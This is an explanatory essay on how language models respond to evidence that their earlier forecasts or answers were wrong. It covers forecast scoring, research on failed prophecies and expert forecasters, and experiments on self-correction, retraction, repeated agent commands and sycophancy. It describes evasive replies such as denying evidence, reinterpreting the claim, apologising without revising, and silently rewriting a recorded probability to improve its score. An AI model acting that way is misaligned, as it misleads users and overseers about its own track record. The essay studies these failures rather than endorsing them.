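# How language models handle evidence that their own earlier prediction was wrong

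## What it means to be wrong about a prediction, and to admit it

A large language model is a program that continues a text, one word or part of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to look up facts and to forecast whether a bill will pass, when a product will ship or who will win an election. Some of these forecasts fail. When a user reports the failure, some replies state plainly that the forecast was wrong. Others dispute the news, claim that the forecast meant something else, or apologise and then continue as if nothing had happened.

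A forecast differs from a factual answer in when it can be checked. If a model writes that a tram line has twelve stops when it has eleven, the answer is already false, and a map would show the error. Nobody can check "the line will open by 30 June" until the line opens or June ends. Forecasters call that point the resolution of the forecast. It may come months later, when the exact wording is easy to lose.

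In an invented example, a user asks a model in January about the Harbour Line, a tram line under construction. The model gives a 90% chance that the line will carry paying passengers by 30 June. On 1 July the user returns with a notice in which the transit agency says that engineers are still testing the signals and no passengers have ridden the line.

### The earlier claim as text

A person who made the January forecast would probably remember it, but a model usually has only text to go on. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, the large set of numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary use doesn't change them, so writing "90%" in January leaves no trace there. The forecast is available to the model in July only if something puts it into the input. For example, the user may continue the same conversation or quote the forecast, or the software around the model may load notes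 it saved from past sessions. Otherwise, if the user asks what it predicted in January, the model can only guess or reply that it cannot tell.

How much of its earlier forecast a model can see depends on how the forecast reaches it. A conversation preserves the exact words, unless the software has cut or summarised the early part because the conversation grew too long. A note in a memory file might read "told user Harbour Line opens in June", which omits the 90% and the condition about paying passengers. A quotation from the user could be inaccurate or invented, so a careful model that can't verify it would reply that if it gave that forecast, the forecast was wrong.

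The company may have replaced the model between January and July while keeping the product's name, in which case the model's "own" forecast came from a different set of weights. The forecast still failed, and the newer model can still report that it did.

The evidence that a prediction failed is also text. If a model's training data end before July, its weights contain no information about whether the line opened. The model has to rely on the text it is given, which may be the agency's notice, a search result, or only the user's word.

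### A missed forecast and a bad forecast

The agency's notice establishes whether the event happened, but it doesn't show whether 90% was an unreasonable forecast in January, given the information available then. A forecaster who sincerely gives 90% expects to be wrong on one in ten such predictions.

If the agency had already published a schedule in January with a September opening date, then 90% for June was a bad forecast, and would have been even if the crews had happened to finish early. But if the track was ready, the tests had gone well, and a flood in mid-June wrecked the signal room, 90% may have been about right even though the forecast missed.

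The Brier score, proposed by the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950, is a common measure of how far a forecast missed. It is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.9², or 0.81, and a forecast of 60% scores 0.36. If the event had happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.16. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

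Squaring the error penalizes confident misses heavily, and it also rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is c and the forecaster states p, the average score is c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p², which equals (p − c)² + c(1 − c). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals c. Forecasters therefore do best over many forecasts by stating the probability they believe. Someone who keeps giving 90% to events whose true chance is 60% will average 0.33, compared with 0.24 for someone who gives 60%.

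A single miss on a 90% forecast is weak evidence of a bad forecaster. A sound forecaster's 90% forecasts come true nine times in ten, so they receive nine Brier scores of 0.01 for every score of 0.81, an average of 0.09. An overconfident forecaster whose 90% forecasts come true only six times in ten is four times as likely to miss on any given occasion (40% against 10%). A user who initially believed the forecaster was sound, at odds of nine to one, should therefore still believe it after one miss, at odds of nine to four.

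A record of several predictions is much stronger evidence than a single one. Suppose the forecaster has given a 90% probability to each of ten independent events. If the forecasts are sound, the chance that six or fewer of the events will happen is only about 1.3%. For the overconfident forecaster, the chance is about 62%. If the same user learns that six or fewer came true, they should now favour overconfidence by more than five to one.

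A calibration test compares stated probabilities with how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if about nine in ten of the 90% forecasts come true, about six in ten of the 60% forecasts, and so on. The test assumes the events are independent, and often they are not. Ten tram lines that wait on the same signal supplier may all open late, and then the ten misses are little more evidence than one. The sample can also be skewed, because a user who comes back only to complain will show the model its misses and none of its hits.

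A single miss refutes only a forecast made with certainty. If the model had given the line a 100% chance of opening by June, or had written that it would certainly open by then, that claim would be wrong no matter how many of the model's later predictions came true.

An honest reply on 1 July about the 90% forecast should therefore say that the line did not open by 30 June and that the model had thought it very likely to. Whether 90% was a mistake is a separate question, and it may or may not have been. Cutting its confidence sharply after every miss would be a new error for the model. If it replied only that unlikely things sometimes happen, that would be true but would leave out that its forecast had failed.

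### Seven responses to one failed forecast

The user has pasted in both the January forecast and the agency's notice. The model's reply might take any of these forms.

| Response | What the model might write on 1 July |
|---|---|
| Admission | "I put the chance that the Harbour Line would carry paying passengers by 30 June at 90%. It did not. That forecast failed." |
| Denial of the evidence | "The Harbour Line opened in June. The notice you pasted must be out of date or fake." |
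| Reinterpretation | "By opening I meant the end of construction, and the crews finished the track in May." |
| Deadline shift | "The Harbour Line is on course to open by 30 September." |
| Excuse | "The line would have opened on time if the signal supplier had delivered." |
| Apology without revision | "You're right, and I'm sorry for the confusion." In its next answer the model plans the user's journey to work on 2 July by way of the Harbour Line. |
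| Silent revision | "The timetable was tight, and an autumn opening looks more likely." The 90% does not come up again. |

Real replies mix these. A new date often arrives together with an excuse, and an apology can introduce almost anything.

An admission must repeat the claim as originally worded and say that it failed. It can leave out regret and explanation. The wording matters most, because a phrase like "my forecast was a bit optimistic" softens what happened.

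Several of the other responses resemble reasonable ones. A model is in denial when it rejects good evidence because that evidence conflicts with its forecast, but it can sensibly doubt the notice if it might be a forgery, and ask for a link or run a search. Forecasts can also be ambiguous. If the model had written only that the line would "be ready", the user and the model could reasonably disagree about whether finished track counts. The forecast should be judged by how a reader in January would have understood it, and the phrase "paying passengers" leaves little room for disagreement.

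Dates raise the same difficulty. If a model forecasts June, then learns in May of trouble with the signals and changes the date to September, that is ordinary forecasting. A new date given on 1 July is also useful to the user, but the model is at fault if it gives that date without saying that its June forecast was wrong.

A model that makes an excuse at least admits that the line did not open, and the excuse may be true. But the 10% chance it gave of the line not opening was meant to cover problems like late suppliers. If the model considered suppliers in January and still arrived at 90%, that 10% included the risk of a late delivery. If it did not consider them, the excuse describes what was wrong with the forecast.

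Apology without revision is the hardest of the seven to spot in a single reply because the apology reads like an admission. It shows only in what the model writes next, which here is the journey plan. An unchanged probability would be weaker evidence. If the user asks about a second tram line and the model again gives 90%, the number may be right, because one miss is little evidence that the first estimate was wrong.

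Silent revision has the opposite profile. The new view may be better than the old one, and a user who never saw the January forecast would find nothing amiss. The loss is to the record. If the model, or a program that tidies its memory file, replaces "90%" with "60%" after the fact, the Brier score falls from 0.81 to 0.36 and nobody has forecast any better. (How to score replies of this kind is a measurement problem with methods of its own.)

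### Prophets and followers

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on followers of failed prophets and on experts whose political forecasts went wrong. Because that research studied people, it provides names for the responses but not evidence about how language models behave.

The best-known case began in 1954, when Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that extraterrestrials had warned her of a great flood on 21 December. She said flying saucers would collect her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under cover, along with several paid observers, and told the story in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). No saucer came. Before dawn on the 21st, Martin wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. In the vocabulary above, this is closest to an excuse,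 because Martin accepted that there was no flood and gave a reason.

According to the three psychologists, the group had shunned publicity but now telephoned the newspapers and held its beliefs more firmly than before. They had expected this, because believers who could persuade more people would take that as a sign that the belief was right after all. They named five conditions for belief to harden in this way. The believer must hold the belief deeply and in a way that affects action, must have taken steps because of it that are hard to undo, and must have the support of other believers. Events must be able to refute the belief, and must do so in a way the believer recognises. A year later Festinger built the case into his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when they hold two clashing beliefs or act against a belief, and that they try to reduce it.

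Thomas Kelly (2025), an independent scholar, argues in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* that the book's central claims are false. He worked from newly unsealed papers of Festinger's and from UFO magazines of the period. The first of the argument's three parts concerns the months before the flood date. The book's case depends on the group having hardly recruited until its prophecy failed. Festinger and his colleagues wrote that Charles Laughead, a physician and Martin's leading follower, had sent an announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers and that apparently none had printed it. Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of a magazine called *Roundhouse*, with a sequel in October. Riecken also wrote in his own notes for 18 December that newspaper publicity "has led to a great deal of proselytizing". If the group was already recruiting, its calls to the press on the 21st are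 much weaker evidence that its behavior changed.

On the night itself, Riecken helped to bring about the response that he was there to observe. Martin's followers revered him as "Brother Henry", a status that he encouraged. When Martin offered a first explanation for the missing saucers, Riecken mocked it and walked out. Laughead followed him, and when Riecken pleaded for help with his doubts, Laughead gave a speech about keeping faith. Riecken then went back in and declared that his doubts were gone, and Martin wrote the message about the light only after that.

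Afterward, the group dissolved. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and she defended neither the flood prophecy nor the message that replaced it in the twenty-four volumes of her later teachings. But Kelly grants that members kept believing for some days, and he found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian ever formally recanted.

Defenders of the theory have responded to him or to the press coverage. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026) reprints a *Psychology Today* column, co-written by the dissonance researcher Cindy Harmon-Jones, that replies to a *New Yorker* article questioning whether cognitive dissonance exists. The column mainly argues that the theory never predicted that belief would always intensify or stay intense for ever. It adds that thousands of later experiments support the theory, whatever happened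 in 1954. This is a fair defence of the theory but a weaker defence of the book, which said that Martin and the Laugheads came through with their faith "firm, unshaken and lasting".

In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas accepts that the study had ethical problems but finds the focus on recruitment narrow, and would have liked more on how the leaders' commitment to UFO belief deepened after the prediction failed. Kelly's paper contains an answer to this. Festinger and his colleagues also discussed the Millerites, American Christians who expected Christ's return in 1844, and did not argue that they should have given up Christianity when he failed to appear. By the same standard, Martin's continued belief in aliens is not a sign that she still believed in the flood.

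On that point Kelly seems to be right, but "recanted" overstates what Martin told the magazine. She said she had never expected a physical pickup, although on the night of 20 December she had more than once sent her followers outside to meet the saucers. She was reinterpreting the prophecy. To admit she was wrong, she would have had to say that the saucers were due and did not come. The Debrief also finds something more nuanced than an admission of error, though it attributes to Martin a remark about spiritual uplift that Kelly's paper attributes to Laughead. Evidently, people can stop believing a prophecy even if the prophet never plainly concedes that it failed.

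*Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985) is about reinterpretation. It had already rejected the claim about recruitment because later studies of other groups did not find the same pattern. J. Gordon Melton, a scholar of American religion, starts from three responses described by the sociologist Joseph Zygmunt. A group may set a new date, blame some force inside or outside the group for the delay, or deny that the prophecy failed and claim that it came true, at least in part. Melton holds that groups usually deny the failure, and that believers do this by reinterpreting the predicted visible event as an invisible one, a process he calls spiritualization.

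Melton's clearest example is the Millerites. When 22 October 1844 passed without Christ's return, a follower named Hiram Edson concluded that Christ had entered the inner part of a sanctuary in heaven that day, rather than coming out of it to return to earth as the Millerites had expected. Edson kept the date but tied it to an event that nobody could check. In another of Melton's cases, about 135 members of a Pentecostal group spent 42 days in fallout shelters waiting for a nuclear war. Afterwards they reread their leader's recorded prophecies and decided that these had never predicted an imminent attack.

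Some Millerites set further dates, including 1854, but each disappointment left fewer people willing to accept the next date. William Miller, whose calculations had started the movement, wrote "I confess my error and acknowledge my disappointment". This is the only plain admission of error among Melton's cases, and Melton describes it as the position of an extreme minority.

Scholars disagree about how typical these cases are. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that the literature suffers from survivorship bias because scholars find the groups that lasted and overlook those that vanished. Kelly reports that of five groups Melton had counted as survivors, two broke up at once, one lost many of its members, and the fate of another is impossible to verify. These findings weaken the claim that groups generally survive a failed prophecy, but they don't refute the narrower observation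 that some believers reinterpret the prophecy, as Edson's account shows.

### Experts who were almost right

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied people whose work includes forecasting. Collins recounts in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock spent almost twenty years on a project in which he asked experts to predict future events and then waited to see what happened. Tetlock's chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* follows experts in real time as events confirm or contradict their forecasts, and examines how much those who "get it wrong" rely on what he calls belief-system defences.

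*Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) describes two defences that the same expert could use to protect a theory. Tetlock asked professional observers of world politics about moments when history might easily have gone another way. They tended to reject what-ifs that undermined their preferred account of the past ("I was not almost wrong") and to welcome those that made a failed forecast look like a near miss ("I was almost right"). The rejections were strongest among experts who scored high on a measure of the need for closure and simplicity.

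CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists three defences in its summary of Tetlock's book: off on timing, close call and bad luck. All three fit the Harbour Line. A forecaster could say that the line will open in September, so the forecast was early; that it would have opened in June with one more week of testing; or that the one-in-ten outcome came up. Any of these can be true on a given occasion, so they are hard to rule out one at a time.

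Tetlock's benchmark was Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should move a belief. It works best when the forecaster commits to some numbers beforehand. Suppose the model had written in January that a delay past June had a 10% chance if its own picture of the project was right, and a 40% chance if the project's critics were right. The delay then shifts the odds towards the critics by a factor of four, however anyone interprets the signals. The forecaster can still blame bad luck, but that explanation becomes harder to believe the more often it is used. If ten independent forecasts each have a 90% chance of being right, four or more will be wrong in only about one such set in eighty.

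## Why models seldom correct what they have already written

In the Harbour Line example, the user came back with a notice and complained. Often nobody complains, and the user moves on to something else while the wrong statement remains a few lines up in the text the model is continuing. The model could stop and correct the statement, but in experiments, models that answer without a separate stage of reasoning seldom do.

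None of these experiments used forecasts. Their evidence comes from factual answers, maths problems, documents with planted errors, and software commands that failed.

### Defending a wrong answer

An early demonstration came from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4 and to the model then behind ChatGPT. A third of the questions asked whether a number was prime. Another third asked whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given university, and the rest asked whether a list of one-way flights connected two cities. A model that got one of these wrong usually had to invent something to support its answer. GPT-4, for instance, denied that 9677 is prime and offered 13 × 745 as a factorisation. (That product is 9685.)

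In a new session, the researchers then asked the same model about the supporting claim alone, for example whether 13 divides 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues named this pattern hallucination snowballing. A hallucination is a confident false statement by a model, and it snowballs when it leads the model to write more of them, including some it would reject in isolation.

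Both models began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before each word, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this is too little to test whether a large number is prime, so the first word is partly a guess. Once a model has written "No", the most natural continuation is a reason for that answer.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering greatly reduced their errors. Both then got every senator question right and at most 30% of the flight questions wrong. But in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still failed, its reasoning contained a false claim that it would reject when asked separately. An error partway through the reasoning could lead to a wrong answer, just as a wrong first word could.

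Both models are long obsolete. The 67% and 87% were also measured on an easier task than noticing an error unaided, because someone had already picked out the doubtful claim and turned it into a question.

### Taking an answer back

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studies retraction, in which a model takes back an answer immediately after giving it, without being asked to check. A model can retract an answer without finding the right one. Retraction differs from confession, in which a model reports its errors because someone asks afterwards.

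A model that lacks the relevant fact has no basis for retracting a wrong answer, so Yang and Jia excluded such cases from their test sets. They used two kinds of question that models often get wrong. One asks for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. The other names a parent and asks for the celebrity child. They collected each model's wrong answers and asked it separate questions about the person it had named. If a model had answered Hillary Clinton to the New York question, they asked it where Clinton was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to these questions contradicted it. They also included right answers, to detect models that retract everything.

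In the test, the model's reply began with the answer and the model continued from there. A larger model labeled whether the continuation retracted the answer, and its labels matched those of human readers on 77 of 80 examples.

Yang and Jia tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters and found that they seldom retracted their answers, but that the answers they did retract were usually wrong. Recall, the share of wrong answers that a model retracted, ranged from 1.5% for Olmo 2 on the parent questions to 25.8% for Llama 3.1 on the birthplace questions. Precision, the share of retractions that concerned wrong answers, was between 77% and 99%.

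How often a model retracts its wrong answers can change with the wording of the question. On birthplace questions, the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 retracted 46% of its wrong answers when the question began "Can you name" and only 6% when it ended with "Just name one". The 70-billion-parameter version retracted 53% of its wrong answers to birthplace questions.

To find out why the models seldom retracted wrong answers, Yang and Jia used a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They trained the probe on 2,400 right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions, with no retractions among them, so that its output would indicate whether the model was treating an answer as correct. They call this output the model's belief for convenience, but the experiment doesn't depend on the model having beliefs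 in any fuller sense.

On the test sets, the probe was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. Measures of the model's uncertainty, such as how much its answers varied when it was asked repeatedly, predicted retraction barely better than chance. So when the model answered, its internal state often marked a wrong answer as right, even though the model could supply the contradicting fact when asked.

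Yang and Jia tested whether that correlation was causal by steering, which means changing the activations directly. They averaged the activations over many right answers and subtracted the average over many wrong ones, which gave a direction from "incorrect" to "correct". They pushed the activations one way or the other along this direction at the last token (word or part of a word) of the model's answer, then let the model continue writing without further changes. The models retracted more than 70% of all answers when pushed towards "incorrect" and almost none when pushed towards "correct".

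The results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama on the birthplace questions show the downside of this. The test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so readers can calculate the last column from the other two.

| Condition | Wrong answers retracted (recall) | Precision | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 25.8% | 90.1% | about 3% |
| Steered towards "incorrect" | 92.7% | 51.6% | about 87% |
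| Steered towards "correct" | 0.7% | 100% | none |
| Fine-tuned to retract | 84.5% | 78.2% | about 24% |

Steering the model towards "incorrect" made it retract nearly everything it had written. This is good evidence that the internal state controls retraction, but such steering would be a terrible remedy.

Part of the effect comes from the model continuing to write. Without steering, Llama ended its reply straight after the name in 74% of the birthplace examples. When steered towards "incorrect", it almost never stopped there and instead added details such as the person's actual birthplace, which exposed the mismatch. Just adding the word "is" after the name, so that the model could not stop there, raised recall from 26% to 57%. But adding "is" did not raise recall on the parent questions, and Qwen2.5, which hardly ever stopped after the name on birthplace questions, still retracted only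 11% of its wrong answers.

Yang and Jia also tried steering on 188 maths solutions in which Llama had made a mistake. When they steered towards "incorrect" around the first error, Llama reached the right final answer in 38% of them. Steering the other way also led to the right answer in 18%, presumably because any disturbance can change a calculation that was going wrong. The direction itself therefore accounted for about 20 of the 38 percentage points.

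Finally, Yang and Jia fine-tuned the models, training them further on a small set of examples in which "is the correct answer" followed right answers and "is not the correct answer" followed wrong ones. Recall on Llama's birthplace questions more than tripled, but the model also rejected about a quarter of its right answers. On the parent questions, recall and precision were both around 90%. When they applied the original probe to the fine-tuned models, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. Training seems to have brought the models' internal state closer to the facts, and not just taught them a new phrase. The test questions were of the same kinds as the training questions, so it is unclear how well these results generalize.

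The study left out reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, because they already often retract what they have written and second-guess themselves needlessly. Its findings apply to quick answers from mostly small models.

### The same error in someone else's words

Zhang's and Yang's experiments compare a model's own text with its answers to fresh questions. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) makes a tighter comparison by changing only who appears to have made the error. Tsui puts the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, the failure can't be due to a lack of knowledge.

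The benchmark has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers (1 + 1 = 3), 1,313 grade-school maths problems with a planted mistake, and 448 harder maths problems with mistakes that language models had really made. Tsui's measure of the self-correction blind spot is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message).

This measure is zero if the error's position makes no difference, and 100% if the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning. Their average accuracies were as follows.

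| Test | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| Grade-school maths | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder maths | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 98% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3 14B, with its reasoning mode off, recovered from about 0.35%.

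Few closed models can be tested this way, because most companies don't let outsiders write the beginning of a reply. Tsui measured a blind spot of 52.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, which was the newest closed model in the test but is now old. Sonnet 4 corrected nearly every trivial error in the user's message, but only 43% of those in its own reply.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better with errors in their own reply. Qwen3 14B has a reasoning mode that can be switched on and off. Averaged over the three tests, its accuracy with errors in its own reply was 12% with reasoning off and 84% with it on. Both modes use the same weights, so the knowledge needed to correct the errors was already in the model with reasoning off.

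Adding the word "Wait" after the error worked almost as well. It cut the average blind spot by 89.3% and raised Qwen3 14B, with reasoning still off, to 87%. "But" and "However" helped somewhat less. Because every item in the benchmark contains an error, these results can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Yang and Jia's steering results suggest this might happen often.

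The 64.5% figure is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because Tsui planted the errors. In a separate test, Tsui showed each of three small models mistakes it had made naturally and left uncorrected, but presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to correct the rest. Blind spots, rather than ignorance, may therefore cause only a small share of real errors in such models, though Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound.

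Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The examples used to turn a raw model into a chatbot are mostly polished answers, so they rarely include a mistake followed by a correction. In five widely used collections, the typical example contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

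To test this, Tsui fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama on 5,306 examples written by a reasoning model, and its blind spot fell by 76%. Almost none of the examples were about maths, but the model improved on maths problems. On grade-school maths, its accuracy when the error was in its own reply rose from 2% to 36%, while its accuracy when the error was in the user's message fell from 65% to 56%. Because the blind-spot score is a ratio, that fall makes the improvement look larger than it is, but most of the improvement is real.

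### Asking for a review in a fresh session

If models handle errors better in other people's text, it might help to have a model review its own work as though it were someone else's. Song (2026) tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Cross-Context Review*. The model had written 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. Song compared reviews in the session that produced the work with reviews in a fresh session that received only the work.

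Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error. Fresh-session reviews scored 28.6%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, and its gap from the fresh-session score was statistically significant. A fresh session that also received the original instructions scored 23.8%.

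The first version of the paper claimed more than the corrected one. Song dropped one run of the single same-session reviews because its records could not be verified, and the remaining evidence does not show that a fresh session beats a single same-session review. The fresh session came first in only one of three runs. Its lead over a second review may partly reflect the language of the review, which also differed between the two conditions. Every method found less than 30% of the planted errors.

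This benefit is much smaller than Tsui's results might suggest. A likely reason is that Song's model, unlike Tsui's models, was asked in every condition to look for errors, and that request may do much of what "Wait" does.

### Repeating a command that has just failed

In the experiments described so far, nothing in the text showed that the model was wrong. Agents regularly get such evidence. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with other software. The model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next command. When a command fails, the text contains both the command and an error message. Of the evidence discussed here, this is the closest to a failed forecast, because the error message arrives after the model has acted and reports what happened rather than a user's opinion.

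Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, a study from August 2026, measured whether the error message makes a model less likely to write the same command again. The measure, called corrective gain, is

G = log P(command, given the text before the attempt) − log P(command, given the text after the failure).

This measure is positive if the record of the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the command. It was negative for all six small models Gumaan tested, and on at least 90% of the individual test items for each model. Gumaan also compared the failed command with three alternatives, one right and two wrong. When only these four commands were considered, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterward.

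The models vary widely around this average. If the software always picked the most likely next token, the smallest model would have repeated the failed command word for word on 43% of the test items, while two of the larger models would have done so on none.

Gumaan then separated the effect of the command's text from the effect of the error message. In some versions, a neutral "Call recorded" replaced the error message, so the command remained but nothing showed that it had failed. The command's presence alone accounted for 83% of the increase. In a second test, where the models had to repair short programs, the error messages made them slightly less likely to repeat the faulty code, but the presence of that code had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. A more detailed message made no measurable difference. Quoting the failed command in the message made repetition slightly more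 likely, and a second failure of the same command raised the likelihood by more.

For these measurements, Gumaan made the failed commands by damaging correct ones, for instance by leaving out a required argument. To see what happens when a model makes its own mistakes, Gumaan let one model with half a billion parameters work freely on 24 office tasks. One task was to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result. The model wrote an invalid save command, received an error, and then repeated the same command four times.

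Across the 24 tasks, 31% of the model's failed commands were exact repeats of earlier failures. Several remedies gave different results:

- Deleting the failed command from the text and trying again raised repeats to 80%. The deletion restored the very text that had led to the mistake, and software that always picks the likeliest next token will produce the same output from the same text.
- Telling the model not to repeat a failed command left repeats at 24%, which is not clearly different from 31%. The model did solve more tasks, 58% against 42%, for reasons Gumaan could not identify.
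- Replacing the failed command with a short description of what went wrong brought repeats down to 16%, though with so few tasks this could be chance.
- Blocking the exact command brought repeats down to 8%, but the model solved no more tasks than before. On the save command, it kept the faulty text and tacked pieces of the error message on to the end.

The deletion result may also apply to forecasts. If a program deletes a failed forecast from a model's notes and changes nothing else, the model may well make the same forecast again. A note saying that the forecast failed, and how, would at least change the text the model works from.

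The largest model Gumaan tested had only 1.7 billion parameters, and within each family the bigger model showed a weaker effect. It is unknown whether the effect exists in the large models that run commercial agents.

### Copying, belief and training

These results support three explanations, which could all be true. Models may copy what is already in the text. They may treat a wrong answer as right when they give it. They may also have seen too few corrections in training.

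Copying has the most direct evidence in Gumaan's experiments, but it can't explain the blind spot alone. In Tsui's tests, the same wrong statement appears in either the user's message or the model's reply, so there is as much to copy in both cases. Copying also doesn't explain the false claims Zhang and colleagues found, such as the factorisation of 9677, because those claims were new.

The steering experiment is the best evidence for false belief, because Yang and Jia changed the models' internal state and this changed whether they retracted their answers. The false-belief explanation also fits snowballing, since a model that treats its answer as right would be expected to support it rather than retract it. It doesn't explain why the internal state is wrong when the same model can supply the right fact on request.

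Models may seldom correct what they have already written partly because the text is in their own turn. Tsui compared activations for the same error in the model's reply and in the user's message, and found a direction that separates the two. Shifting the activations towards "user's message" raised the small Llama's accuracy on grade-school maths from 2% to as much as 31%, while a random shift of the same size had almost no effect. Models can also become more confident in an answer just from seeing that they chose it, an effect known as choice-supportive bias. Yang and Jia's direction for "correct" and Tsui's for "user's message" might be related, but neither study compared them.

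"Wait" seems to work differently. It barely moved the activations along Tsui's direction, yet it led the models to correct themselves. Tsui suspects that it draws on passages in the original training text where a writer stops to reconsider.

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose a mathematical explanation for the blind spot, a model's failure to correct its own errors. They describe how a small error in a model's internal state changes from one token to the next, and multiply these changes together into a single operator, F. Its spectral radius ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue, indicates whether errors grow or fade. According to their theory, the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, and a word like "Wait" overcomes it if the word's relative effect on the internal state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

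The argument is unsound. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word would pass it, and Petrova and Vejsiu call it vacuous above that point. They use ρ = 0.95 to explain why "Wait" works, but their theory implies that there is no blind spot at that value. Their proof derives that the word's effect must be below the threshold, then concludes that it must be above it. They also report an average blind spot of 64.5% across four text models, but their figures for the four models average about 36%.

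Training data explains more of the evidence than any other factor. It accounts for the difference between reasoning models and others, and two separate fine-tuning experiments improved correction by adding examples of it. This explanation is compatible with false belief, because Yang and Jia's fine-tuning worked at least partly by making the model's internal state more accurate. Most plausibly, ordinary chatbot training gives a model little practice in questioning its own text, so it treats a wrong answer as right unless something prompts it to check. In very small models, copying makes the problem worse.

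Forecasts add a difficulty missing from these tests, because the evidence against a forecast may not exist when the model makes it. When the model gave the Harbour Line a 90% chance in January, nothing contradicted it, so even a model with perfectly accurate internal states would have had nothing to retract. The contradiction arrives in July, when the user pastes in the agency's notice. If the user asks only for a translation, the model has to connect the notice, unprompted, with its forecast from six months earlier in the conversation. Gumaan's models repeated the command even though the error message was right next to it.

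## Holding on and giving way when an answer is challenged

On 1 July, the user in the Harbour Line example might leave out the agency's notice and write only, "I think you got that wrong." A model may respond by repeating its answer more firmly, or it may agree at once and apologise. The same model can do both, because its earlier answer, which is still in the text, and the user's objection both affect the reply.

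Researchers call it sycophancy when a model changes an answer to agree with a user who has given no good reason. The experiments on this concern factual answers, opinions on health claims and requests for advice, and none used forecasts.

### The same question, asked twice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in one experiment, reported in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google.

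Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model chose between two latitudes for a city, for example 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It got about three-quarters of these questions right. In the second turn, the model saw the question again, read some advice from another language model, and gave a final answer. The adviser did not exist. The researchers made up both its answer and its accuracy, and they varied three things:

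- The text showed the model's first answer, or "xx" in its place.
- The adviser picked the same option as the model or the opposite one, or "xx" replaced its answer too.
- The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 100%.

Nobody could run this experiment on people, because they remember what they have just answered, while a model shown "xx" has no record of its first choice. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options, rescaled to match how often it was right. This meant they didn't have to add to the text by asking the model how confident it was.

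The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first. The figure of about 12% follows from the other numbers in its column.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Same option | almost 0% | 0% |
| Opposite option | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

Without advice, the model switched answers about one time in eight when its first answer was hidden, and never when it could see that answer. The switches come from randomness in how a model picks its words and from small changes in the prompt.

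Seeing its earlier answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. That answer had come from the same weights and the same question, so it added no information about the city. This is choice-supportive bias, the tendency to value an option more after picking it, which psychologists had already described in people.

### Three other explanations

The model might have just copied the letter it saw. To test this, Kumaran's team asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always gets right. In some trials they replaced its first answer with the wrong one. A model that only copied would have kept the wrong answers as often as the right ones, but the model they tested changed 74.5% of the wrong answers and only 8.8% of the right ones.

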